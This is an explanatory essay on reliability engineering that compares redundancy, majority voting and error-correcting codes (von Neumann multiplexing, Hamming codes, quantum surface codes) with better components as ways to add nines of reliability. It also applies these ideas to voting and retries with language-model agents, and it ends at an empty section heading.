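# Redundancy and Error Correction Versus Better Components as Ways to Add Nines of Reliability

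## What a nine is and the two ways to add one

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job when someone uses it. Engineers can raise it by making the parts fail less often, or by using more parts than the job needs and combining them so that the system survives when some fail. The extra parts are called redundancy, and when the combination also corrects wrong results, as a vote among three computers does, engineers call it error correction. For example, aircraft carry several flight computers, and memory chips store extra bits alongside the data. People who build software on AI models now face the same choice, between running a model several times with checks and paying for a better model.

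### Counting in nines

Engineers describe high reliability by the number of nines in the success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 |

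A component errs on one use with probability q and does not err with probability p = 1 − q. Its number of nines is −log₁₀ q, which need not be a whole number. For example, a success rate of 99.5% means q = 0.005, or about 2.3 nines. Failure rates are easier to compare than success rates. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it removes nine out of every ten failures.

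Operators of online services often measure nines by uptime. By Google's *Availability Table*, a service with two nines may be down for 3.65 days a year, and one with three nines for 8.76 hours. According to *Embracing Risk*, Google itself measures the share of requests that succeed, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up, which makes uptime less informative. Counting per use also suits AI models, because a model can be available all the time and still give wrong answers.

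A number of nines means little without a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask for a failure definition, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence before they accept any reliability claim. They would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, while a tester who checks only final answers would count it as a success, so they would report different numbers of nines for the same system. The number also depends on how severe an error must be to count. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is nine nines per hour, but the target doesn't cover minor failures such as faulty cabin lights.

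### Why long chains need nines

Suppose a job has n steps, each building on the ones before, so a single mistake spoils the result. If every step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened earlier, then two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and all n succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed | Length at which the odds are even |
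|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | about 69,000 steps |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a thousand-step job succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. When n × q is small, a chain of n steps that each fail with probability q fails with a probability of about n × q. A thousand-step job therefore has three fewer nines than its steps, so steps with five nines give a job with two. The same arithmetic applies to online services that call other services. *The Calculus of Service Availability* describes how the failures of everything a service relies on add up and limit its availability.

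*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts the rule to calculate how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to some level s. That length is ln s / ln p, and the last column of the table uses this formula with s = 0.5. Improving a component from 98% to 99% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it roughly doubles the number of steps a chain can have before its chance of success falls to 50%.

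### The same nine by two routes

If a component fails once in 100 uses and the job can tolerate only one failure in 1,000, the direct route is to replace it with one that fails once in 1,000 uses. The rest of the system stays the same, and most of the expense is in designing, buying or training the better component.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described this route to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy thought his five years at Tesla had added two or three more, but he was unsure of the count, so this is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) combines it with the pⁿ rule and concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the length of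 the task, because at any fixed p a person has to check the work every so many steps. By the same formula, each added nine makes the interval between checks about ten times longer, and if Karpathy is right, each of these increases takes the same amount of work.

Redundancy uses several copies of the component that fails once in 100 uses. With three copies doing the same work, a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. If the copies fail independently, two or more fail on the same use only about 3 times in 10,000. In theory, then, three mediocre components are more reliable than the one good component by half a nine. However, each use costs three times as much to run, and the voter can itself fail.

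### What independence means

The figure of 3 in 10,000 assumes that the failures are independent. Two failures are independent when knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. You can multiply their probabilities only if this is true.

A traveller with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, each of which fails on one night in 100. If the clocks run on batteries from different packs, a dead battery in one doesn't affect the other, so both fail on only one night in 10,000. If they are instead plugged into the same wall socket, and only power cuts ever stop them, they always fail together. Both then fail on one night in 100, so the second clock adds no reliability.

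Most real systems lie between these extremes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail together, and even a small share of such failures can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. If one failure in ten strikes all three voting copies at once, the trio errs on about one use in 800, which is slightly worse than the single better component. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below one in 1,000, because the shared failures alone occur that often.

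Dependence between failures, which undermines redundancy, makes a chain of steps more reliable. A job of a thousand steps, each 99.9% reliable, succeeds 37% of the time if the steps fail independently. If all the failures instead occur in the same one run out of a thousand, the other 999 succeed. The average error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how reliable a chain or a redundant system will be.

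### Models, agents and steps

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but answers still vary somewhat. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order changes with the number of requests the server processes together.

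One model can therefore provide all the copies. A developer who sends it the same prompt five times has five components, in the sense used above, and pays for five calls but needs no new engineering.

These copies may not fail independently. Consider two models that each give a wrong answer 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of error on every question. The second always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and the rest right. Repeated sampling helps the first model a great deal but doesn't help the second, although both score 99% on a test. Rabanser and colleagues also criticize average accuracy for hiding this difference, and they propose running each task several times to measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails. On their scale the second model gets a perfect score for consistency, which is useful in a product but doesn't make voting more accurate. Real models make some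 errors of both kinds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that letting several model-written programs vote gave less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and takes in the result before choosing again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes this from a workflow, in which programmers fix the sequence of calls beforehand. The designer of a workflow therefore knows n, while the designer of an agent usually has to estimate it.

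A step is one unit of an agent's work that can be right or wrong and that later work depends on. The person measuring chooses how large a step is. Ten moves that are each right 99.9% of the time make one larger step that is right about 99% of the time, so per-step error rates from two studies are comparable only if their steps are about the same size.

Agents roughly follow the pⁿ rule. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, all now well behind the best, and found that a pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success tended to stay near perfect up to some length and then collapse.

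The rule's weak point is its assumption that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the main test, where models answered without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half its runs. Under the pⁿ rule, that corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 95.5% per step. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, even when the researchers supplied a history with no mistakes, and it fell further when they planted mistakes there. For a task that one error ruins, only the effect of length matters, because the effect of earlier mistakes begins after the task has already failed. Models that reasoned in writing before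 answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, and they kept going far longer. These figures are out of date because they come from 2025 models, but measuring p on the first step of a long job still risks overestimating it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, compare the two routes for language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, it takes just over a million moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first mistake after about 100 moves, on average, and even with six nines per move, only about one run in three would be free of errors. Meyerson and colleagues took votes on every move from a fairly small model and finished without an error, where most developers would have waited for a better model. The puzzle suits voting unusually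 well, since each move has one right answer and a program can compare answers exactly.

Redundancy in such systems takes the form of voting, verifiers or retries, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats all three within a single model. In a vote, several calls answer the same question and the most common answer wins. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a unit test, a proof checker or another model. A retry is a new attempt after a detected failure.

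### The questions in order

Someone who has to add a nine, or judge whether a colleague has added one, can work through six questions.

1. What would redundancy gain if failures were independent? This takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and if even that figure falls short, more copies are unlikely to be the answer.
2. Are the failures independent? Only measurements on the actual components can settle this.
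3. Which form of redundancy fits? A vote needs answers that one can compare, a verifier needs mistakes that are easier to spot than to avoid, and a retry needs some sign that the first attempt failed.
4. Where in the chain should it go? A check after every step is expensive, and a check at the end may find a job that is already beyond repair.
5. Would a better component be cheaper?
6. Did the system really gain the nine? A failure rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials to establish. The fair comparison is with the best single component, as Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out, because a designer who turns redundancy down still has to choose one component to deploy.

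## Working out what voting gains when failures are independent

### Three copies and a vote

Engineers call a system of three copies and a majority voter triple modular redundancy. Its result is right if all three copies are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly one copy errs. Any of the three could be the one that errs, and each of these cases has probability p²(1 − p). Adding the cases gives the success rate of the trio:

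p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

By the same reasoning, the trio's error rate is 3q² − 2q³. When q is small, this is roughly 3q², because three pairs of copies can fail together. If q = 0.1, the trio errs on 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028 of its uses. If q = 0.01, it errs on about 0.0003, the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000.

Voting therefore raises a component's reliability from one nine to about 1.6, or from two nines to about 3.5. The better component gains more because the formula squares q, so adding a nine to each copy adds almost two nines to the trio. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) likewise concluded that redundancy greatly improves a computer that is already reliable, but does little for an unreliable one and can even harm it. They proposed redundancy as a supplement to good components and simple design.

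### More copies

With n copies, where n is odd to rule out ties, the vote is wrong when at least (n + 1)/2 of them err. The probability that exactly k copies err is C(n, k) × qᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. The system's error rate is the sum of these terms for k from (n + 1)/2 to n. When q is small, the first term is by far the largest, so the system's error rate is about 10q³ with five copies and about 35q⁴ with seven.

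| Error rate of one copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | 7 copies | 9 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0086 | 0.0027 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 | 0.00000001 |

Reaching three nines by voting takes nine copies of a component that is 90% reliable, but only three copies of one that is 99% reliable. If each copy has an error rate of 0.4, voting among nine copies doesn't reach even 90% reliability.

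Voting lowers reliability when p is below one half, as the top row shows. The majority is then more likely to be wrong than right, and adding copies makes a wrong majority even more likely. At one half, voting changes nothing. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, compares this to democracy, which by the same arithmetic works only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

These formulas apply to outputs with two possible values, such as a single bit, where two wrong copies always agree. If wrong answers can differ, the right one may win with less than half the votes.

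### The voter can fail too

The calculation so far assumes a perfect voter. If the voter works with probability v, and any voter failure spoils the result, the success rate becomes v × (3p² − 2p³). For small error rates, the system's error rate is then roughly the voter's error rate plus 3q². To reach three nines with components that err once in 100 uses, the voter must err on fewer than about 7 uses in 10,000. The voter must always be more reliable than the target for the whole system, because its failures add to those of the components.

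A trio with a poor voter can be less reliable than a single component. The two are equally reliable when v = 1/(3p − 2p²), which for small q means the voter fails about as often as one component. This break-even value is lowest at p = 0.75, where it equals 8/9, so a voter that works less than 89% of the time never helps, as the course notes *N-Modular Redundancy* point out. This is rarely a problem in hardware, since a circuit that compares three bits is much simpler than the computers that produce them.

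Designers can also triplicate the voter, so that each stage has three copies of the component and three voters. Each voter compares all three outputs and feeds one copy in the next stage. If one voter fails, only one copy in the next stage gets a wrong input, and the next round of voting corrects the result. With components that are right 90% of the time and voters that are right 99% of the time, a single voter gives a success rate of 96.2%. Three voters give 97.17%, almost as good as the 97.2% of a perfect voter. However, the three signals must be combined into one at the end of the chain, so the last voter remains a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone brings down the system.

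Voting between stages also helps when a system is too unreliable to benefit from being triplicated whole. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of getting through its mission. Three such computers and a perfect voter would have only a 31% chance. But if the designer splits the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, each has about a 98% chance of working. Triplicating every module and voting after each one raises the computer's chance to 95%. Meyerson and colleagues used the same principle when they took a vote on every move of the Towers of Hanoi.

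Dividing the computer into more modules requires more voters, and eventually the voters' own failures outweigh the benefit. For voters that work 99.9% of the time, Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that the best number of modules is about 1,000, when each module is as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that feeds it. The computer then succeeds 98.8% of the time but needs six times the original hardware. With 67 modules, it succeeds 95% of the time and needs only 3.2 times the original hardware.

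### Parts that break and stay broken

The formula 3p² − 2p³ treats each use as a fresh start. On a spacecraft, a component that breaks usually stays broken, so p falls as the mission goes on. The simplest model gives a working component the same chance of breaking in every hour. Its probability of still working at time t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and 1/λ is the mean life. Substituting this for p gives the probability that a trio still has a working majority:

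3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt)

The area under this curve is the mean life of the trio, 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ), so a triplicated system lasts on average only five sixths as long as a single component. With three components running, the first failure comes after an average of 1/(3λ). One of the remaining two fails after another 1/(2λ) on average, which leaves no working majority and brings the total to 5/(6λ).

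Still, the trio is the better choice for short missions. The two curves cross at p = 0.5, when λt = ln 2, or about 69% of one component's mean life. Before then the trio is more likely to be working, and afterward the single component is. The advantage is largest early on. In Malaiya's example, where each component has a mean life of one year, reliability stays above 95% for 0.05 years (about 18 days) with a single component and 0.145 years (about 53 days) with a trio. For a mission that needs three nines, the same formulas give less than nine hours for the single component and nearly seven days for the trio.

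More copies make this pattern stronger. The mean life is 0.78/λ with five copies and approaches 0.69/λ as the number grows. A very large panel almost certainly works until half of its members have broken, and then it fails. Mean life is therefore a poor way to compare redundant systems, since a buyer who looked only at it would reject the trio for a one-week mission.

A system that can recognize its broken copies and drop them does much better, because it needs only one working copy. Its mean life with three copies is 11/(6λ), according to *N-Modular Redundancy*. When the last two copies disagree, however, a vote can't settle which one is right. Malaiya notes that picking one at random gives a 50% chance of keeping the good one. Replacing broken copies during the mission also helps, and a three-copy system can keep working while someone swaps a unit.

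### Von Neumann's bundles

If every part of a machine is unreliable, including the voters, then checking the voters with another vote requires another unreliable voter. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman. John von Neumann worked on it in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956. In his model, each component is a gate, a simple device that turns input bits into one output bit, and it gives the wrong output with probability q.

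Von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), began with ordinary triplication, using gates that output the majority of three bits. If each input to such a gate is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

q + (1 − 2q)(3x² − 2x³)

The output of a circuit can never be more reliable than its last gate, but triplication can stop errors from building up as signals pass through many gates. If the gate's error probability q is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error rate at a steady level below one half, and when q is small this level is only slightly above q. If q is 1/6 or more, each round of voting moves the error rate closer to one half, until the output no longer depends on the input.

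A complete circuit also has to compute between votes, and von Neumann's construction could do this only if q was below 0.0073. Each additional layer of the circuit roughly tripled the number of gates, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which he put above the number of electrons in the universe.

His second scheme, multiplexing, avoids both the floor and the rapid growth in size. He worked it out for NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. The scheme has four steps.

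1. Replace each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same bit. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1. If at most 7% do, it counts as a 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
2. Replace each gate with a bank of N gates. Each gate in the bank takes one wire from each of the two input bundles and produces one wire of the output bundle.
3. Split every wire of the output bundle in two and shuffle the wires, so that each pair entering the next bank comes from unrelated places.
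4. Send the shuffled wires through a second bank of N NAND gates. This pulls the bundle towards agreement but also swaps 0 and 1, so shuffle again and use a third bank to swap them back. The second and third banks together form the restoring stage.

For example, suppose that q = 0.005 and that two large bundles should both carry a 1, but 3% of the wires in each are wrong. A working NAND gate in the first bank gives the wrong output if either input is wrong, so about 6.4% of the output wires are wrong, including those caused by the gates' own errors. A working gate in the second bank gives the wrong output only if both inputs are wrong, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The gates' own errors add another 0.5%, so about 0.9% of the wires are wrong after the second bank. The third bank raises the figure to about 2.3%. The result of the calculation therefore has a smaller share of wrong wires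 than the input bundles did, even though every gate was unreliable.

The shuffling keeps the failures independent. The two halves of a split wire always carry the same bit, so a gate that received both could not correct anything. Von Neumann also warned that in circuits with feedback, where a signal returns to the gate it came from, a machine without shuffling could keep repeating its errors.

A malfunction now requires many wires in one bundle to be wrong at once. In a larger bundle, the share of wrong wires varies less by chance. For q = 0.005, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of N wires has a safety margin of 0.062 × √N standard deviations, which is about 2 for 1,000 wires and 6.2 for 10,000. The table from his lectures shows that the chance of exceeding the margin falls very steeply as the bundle grows. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, found the original figures slightly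 off and recalculated them.

| Wires per bundle | Malfunction rate, von Neumann | Malfunction rate, recalculated | Nines, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 18.0 |
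| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ | 22.3 |

A single gate with q = 0.005 has 2.3 nines. A bank with bundles of 1,000 wires is less reliable than the single gate, and one with bundles of 2,000 is barely more reliable. Beyond 2,000 wires, each additional nine takes roughly another 1,200 wires per bundle.

Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds. If every tube erred once in 200 uses, the machine would make about 2.5 million errors per second without redundancy. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Each gate would become three banks of about 14,000 gates, so the machine would need about 42,000 times as many gates. Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of his day, although he thought it might suit something with parts as small and numerous as the brain's.

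Multiplexing also has a threshold. If q is 0.0107 or more, the malfunction rate stays above a fixed level however large the bundles are. The analysis assumes that every gate has the same error rate at all times and for all inputs, which von Neumann himself called unrealistic. It also assumes perfect wiring, but Gács (1986) objects in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that such intricate wiring would need ever longer wires as the circuit grows, and that long wires are likely to fail.

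### How bad the parts can be

Von Neumann's thresholds of 0.0073 and 0.0107 were limits of his particular designs. Later theorists looked for limits that apply to every design, and found exact ones for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

| Inputs per gate | Highest tolerable error rate per gate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |

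Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the maximum tolerable noise for two-input NAND gates is (3 − √7)/4. Hajek and Weller, in an earlier paper of the same title, proved that the limit for three inputs is exactly 1/6, the figure from von Neumann's argument about repeated voting. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the formula for every odd number of inputs. A gate with more inputs can tolerate more errors because it takes a larger vote, but it may also be harder to build well.

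Below these limits, a circuit of any size can keep its final error rate at some fixed level under one half, which is a much weaker guarantee than several nines. With majority gates that err 15% of the time, just under the limit of 1/6, von Neumann's formula for repeated voting gives an error rate that settles at about 31%.

Uniformity can matter as well as average quality. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, considered two-input gates with an error rate somewhat below the 8.9% limit. If all the gates have exactly this error rate, reliable computation is possible. But if an adversary can make some of them perfect, formulas can compute almost no function reliably. Close to the limit, a design depends on keeping its signals at particular average levels, and unexpectedly good gates shift those levels. The result doesn't affect a manufacturer who can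 test the gates and sort them by quality before use.

The limits on gates don't apply to relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays, properly connected, form a circuit as reliable as the designer likes, however poor the individual relays. One such arrangement replaces a single contact with two parallel paths, each containing two contacts in a row. If each contact closes with probability x, current can flow with probability 2x² − x⁴. When contacts that should close fail to do so 1% of the time, the group fails about 0.04% of the time. When contacts that should stay open close by mistake 1% of the time, the group does so about 0.02% of the time. There is no threshold because the wiring combines the contacts, without a voter that could err. The wires still have to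 be perfect, as with von Neumann's bundles.

### How much redundancy is unavoidable

Theorists also asked whether a cleverer design could avoid most of the overhead. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains Evans and Schulman's proof that some of it is unavoidable. A gate that errs with probability q passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2q)² of the information that its correct output would carry about any one input of the circuit. Information therefore shrinks by this factor at every layer. A gate with k inputs can offset the loss by drawing on k separate paths, but only if k(1 − 2q)² is greater than 1. If it isn't, the output of a large circuit is almost unrelated to its inputs. This rules out reliable computation when q is at least 1/2 − 1/(2√k), even in circuits where one gate can feed several others.

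When q is lower, the same argument gives a minimum number of layers. For a function of many inputs, two-input gates that err 1% of the time need at least 6% more layers than perfect gates, and gates that err 5% of the time need at least 44% more. The extra layers slow the circuit, so unreliable parts add delay as well as hardware.

The number of gates has a lower bound too. According to Gács, von Neumann's design needs a constant times n × log n unreliable gates to replace a circuit of n perfect ones. The logarithm appears because a circuit with ten times as many gates needs one more nine of reliability from each, and each nine adds a fixed number of wires to every bundle. According to *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study from the developers of PRISM, a program for checking such designs, later work proved that this logarithmic factor is enough for every function and unavoidable for some. A better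 design can still reduce the constant, which was enormous in von Neumann's.

### Why redundancy still needs good parts

Von Neumann had hoped to explain how a brain can be reliable when its cells are not. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose model of the neuron von Neumann had adapted, recalled that von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings." McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that the scheme required better neurons than von Neumann could expect in a real brain, and far too many of them.

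By McCulloch's account, von Neumann's method needed three ranks of 5,000 neurons to get from one error in 200 uses to one in a million. Leo Verbeek later needed only 10 neurons per rank, because he let each neuron receive every wire in the bundle instead of just two. That makes each neuron more complicated, yet Verbeek still assumed that it errs only once in 200 uses. McCulloch also pointed out that repeating a message is wasteful compared with encoding it, as error-correcting codes do.

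With redundancy among gates, a designer can therefore use adequate parts instead of very good ones, but not parts below a minimum quality. A designer whose parts are close to that minimum gains most by improving them first, because every improvement also reduces the number of copies needed.

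## Using error-correcting codes, and what component quality does to their cost

### Correcting a flipped bit

Triple modular redundancy needs two extra copies of everything. An error-correcting code protects data with fewer extra bits, because each check bit covers several data bits. Richard Hamming invented the first such code in 1950 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where an error-prone punched card reader had frustrated him. His (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four data bits.

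Number the seven bits from 1 to 7. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are the check bits, and bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the data. The sender sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

- Group 1 consists of bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 consists of bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 consists of bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To send the data 1011, the sender transmits 0110011. Suppose bit 6 flips on the way and 0110001 arrives. The receiver counts two 1s in group 1, three in group 2 and one in group 4, so groups 2 and 4 fail the check. Adding their numbers gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit.

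The same sum finds any single flipped bit, including a check bit, because each position belongs to a different combination of groups. Three checks have 2³ = 8 possible outcomes, one for each of the seven positions and one for no error.

Tripling every bit also corrects a single error, but it adds eight bits, while Hamming's code adds three. However, tripling can correct one error in each trio, and Hamming's code can correct only one in the whole block. If each bit flips independently with probability q = 0.01, the two compare as follows.

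| Method | Bits sent for four data bits | Chance that the data arrive wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 3.9% |
| Hamming (7,4) | 7 | 0.20% |
| Tripling | 12 | 0.12% |

Longer Hamming codes need even fewer check bits per data bit, but they work only with components that are already good. Seven check bits can protect 120 data bits, an overhead of less than 6%, but the code still corrects only one error among all 127 bits. More than one bit flips in 36% of blocks at q = 0.01, which makes the code nearly useless, but in only about eight blocks in a billion at q = 0.000001.

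### Distance, errors and erasures

The distance of a code, written d, is the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. Hamming's (7,4) code and tripling both have a distance of 3.

The number of failures a code can correct depends on its distance, d, and on whether the receiver knows where the failures are. An erasure is a failure whose location is known, such as a blank where a bit should be. A code can fill in up to d − 1 erasures because any two valid messages differ in at least d positions, so with d − 1 positions blank, the rest still match only one valid message.

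A flipped bit looks like any other bit, so the decoder has to choose the valid message closest to what arrived. If any two valid messages differ in at least d bits, this choice is certain to be right only when at most (d − 1)/2 bits flipped, rounded down when d is even. With tripling, the valid messages are 000 and 111, so d is 3. If 000 is sent and two bits go blank, the remaining 0 still identifies the message, but if two bits flip so that 011 arrives, the decoder wrongly chooses 111.

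A code can also correct a mixture of errors and erasures, as long as twice the number of errors plus the number of erasures is less than the code's distance d. Each silent failure (an error) therefore uses up as much of the distance as two reported ones (erasures). The same holds for whole components. To survive t failures, a designer needs t + 1 copies if every failed copy reports its failure, but 2t + 1 if failed copies give wrong results that look right.

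Three copies that each fail silently once in 100 uses give a wrong majority about 3 times in 10,000. If the copies always report their failures, the system fails only when all three fail at once, which happens once in a million uses. Reporting failures raises reliability from 3.5 nines to six without adding copies. A language model that abstains instead of guessing offers the same advantage.

### What a code requires

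A code needs a known set of valid messages and a decoder that reliably finds the valid message closest to the one received. Storage and transmission meet both conditions. The sender has the complete message before any noise can reach it, and a fixed rule for the check bits determines which messages are valid, whatever the data mean. The decoder can be a small circuit, although its failures add to the system's, as a voter's do.

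Writing a program doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has the correct program in advance to calculate check bits from. Being close to a correct program also means little, since one wrong character can break a program and two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. Voting, which is how a code that repeats the message is decoded, is easier to apply here, but only where a program can compare the answers.

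Quantum computers do meet both conditions, and they show most clearly how redundancy and component quality work together.

### Codes for quantum computers

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, devices that can hold a combination of 0 and 1 but easily lose it. In 2024 the best machines with many qubits performed two-qubit operations with about three nines of reliability, while many applications need more than ten nines. Designers can't simply triplicate a qubit, because an unknown qubit state can't be copied, but they can spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits.

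The surface code arranges d × d data qubits in a square grid, with d² − 1 measure qubits between them. In every cycle, each measure qubit checks the parity of up to four neighbouring data qubits, much as Hamming's check bits do, without revealing the data. Ordinary software then works out which errors probably occurred. The code needs 2d² − 1 qubits in total, which is 17 at distance d = 3 and 97 at d = 7.

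A larger code can correct more errors, but its extra qubits also introduce more. As with von Neumann's gates, there is a threshold error rate, and *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding "self defeating" above it. In simulations for *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the surface code's threshold was a physical error rate of 0.7% to 0.8%, though it varies with the type of noise and the decoder.

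Well below the threshold, the error rate of the logical qubit follows a simple relation:

logical error rate ≈ A × (q / q_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here q is the physical error rate, q_th is the threshold and A is a constant that depends on the machine. The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can make a code of distance d fail, so the formula has the same form as 3q² for three voting copies and 10q³ for five. Physicists write Λ (lambda) for q_th / q, the factor by which the logical error rate falls when the distance increases by two.

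Taking logarithms gives the logical qubit (d + 1)/2 × log₁₀ Λ nines, apart from the constant. Redundancy determines the first factor and component quality the second, so improving either one increases the gain from improving the other. Making components ten times better adds one nine for an unprotected qubit, but four for a logical qubit of distance 7.

### What one more nine costs

The relation also gives the number of qubits needed to add a nine. The table uses A = 0.03, which fits the Google chip described below, and rounds the largest numbers.

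| Nines per cycle | Qubits if q is 90% of the threshold (Λ = 1.11) | Qubits if q is 47% of the threshold (Λ = 2.14) | Qubits if q is 10% of the threshold (Λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,400 | 161 | 17 |
| 4 | 23,800 | 449 | 49 |
| 5 | 45,600 | 881 | 97 |
| 6 | 76,000 | 1,457 | 161 |

To reach six nines, for example, the code must reduce 0.03 to 0.000001, a factor of 30,000. With Λ = 10, an exponent of 5 is enough, so the distance is 9 and the code needs 161 qubits. With Λ = 1.11, the exponent must be 98, so the distance is 195. Going from five nines to six takes 64 more qubits if the components' error rate is a tenth of the threshold, and about 30,000 more if it is just below the threshold.

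Simulations also show that adding a nine takes many more qubits when physical error rates are near the threshold. In *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, a physical error rate of 0.5% was about two thirds of the threshold. At that rate, going from distance 3 to distance 17 reduced logical errors only about 15-fold, a gain of 1.2 nines for 34 times as many qubits. *Lattice surgery for near-term experimental logical qubit entanglement creation in planar architectures* (2026) examined an operation that links two logical qubits. With noise just below the threshold, increasing the distance by two reduced errors by only 4% or 12%, depending on the logical state. With noise about a quarter lower, the reductions were about 30% or 50%. Adding a nine takes 56 such increases at 4% each, but only six or seven at 30%.

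Designers close to the threshold should therefore improve their components first. Google's *Exponential suppression of bit or phase flip errors with repetitive error correction* (2021) estimated that keeping the number of qubits reasonable requires a Λ of about 10. The physical error rate needed to reach a given Λ depends on which operations err most. According to *Quantum computing at the MegaQuOp scale* (2026), earlier simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1% gave a Λ of about 12 when all operations were equally noisy, but about 6 under another common noise model.

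### Experiments below the threshold

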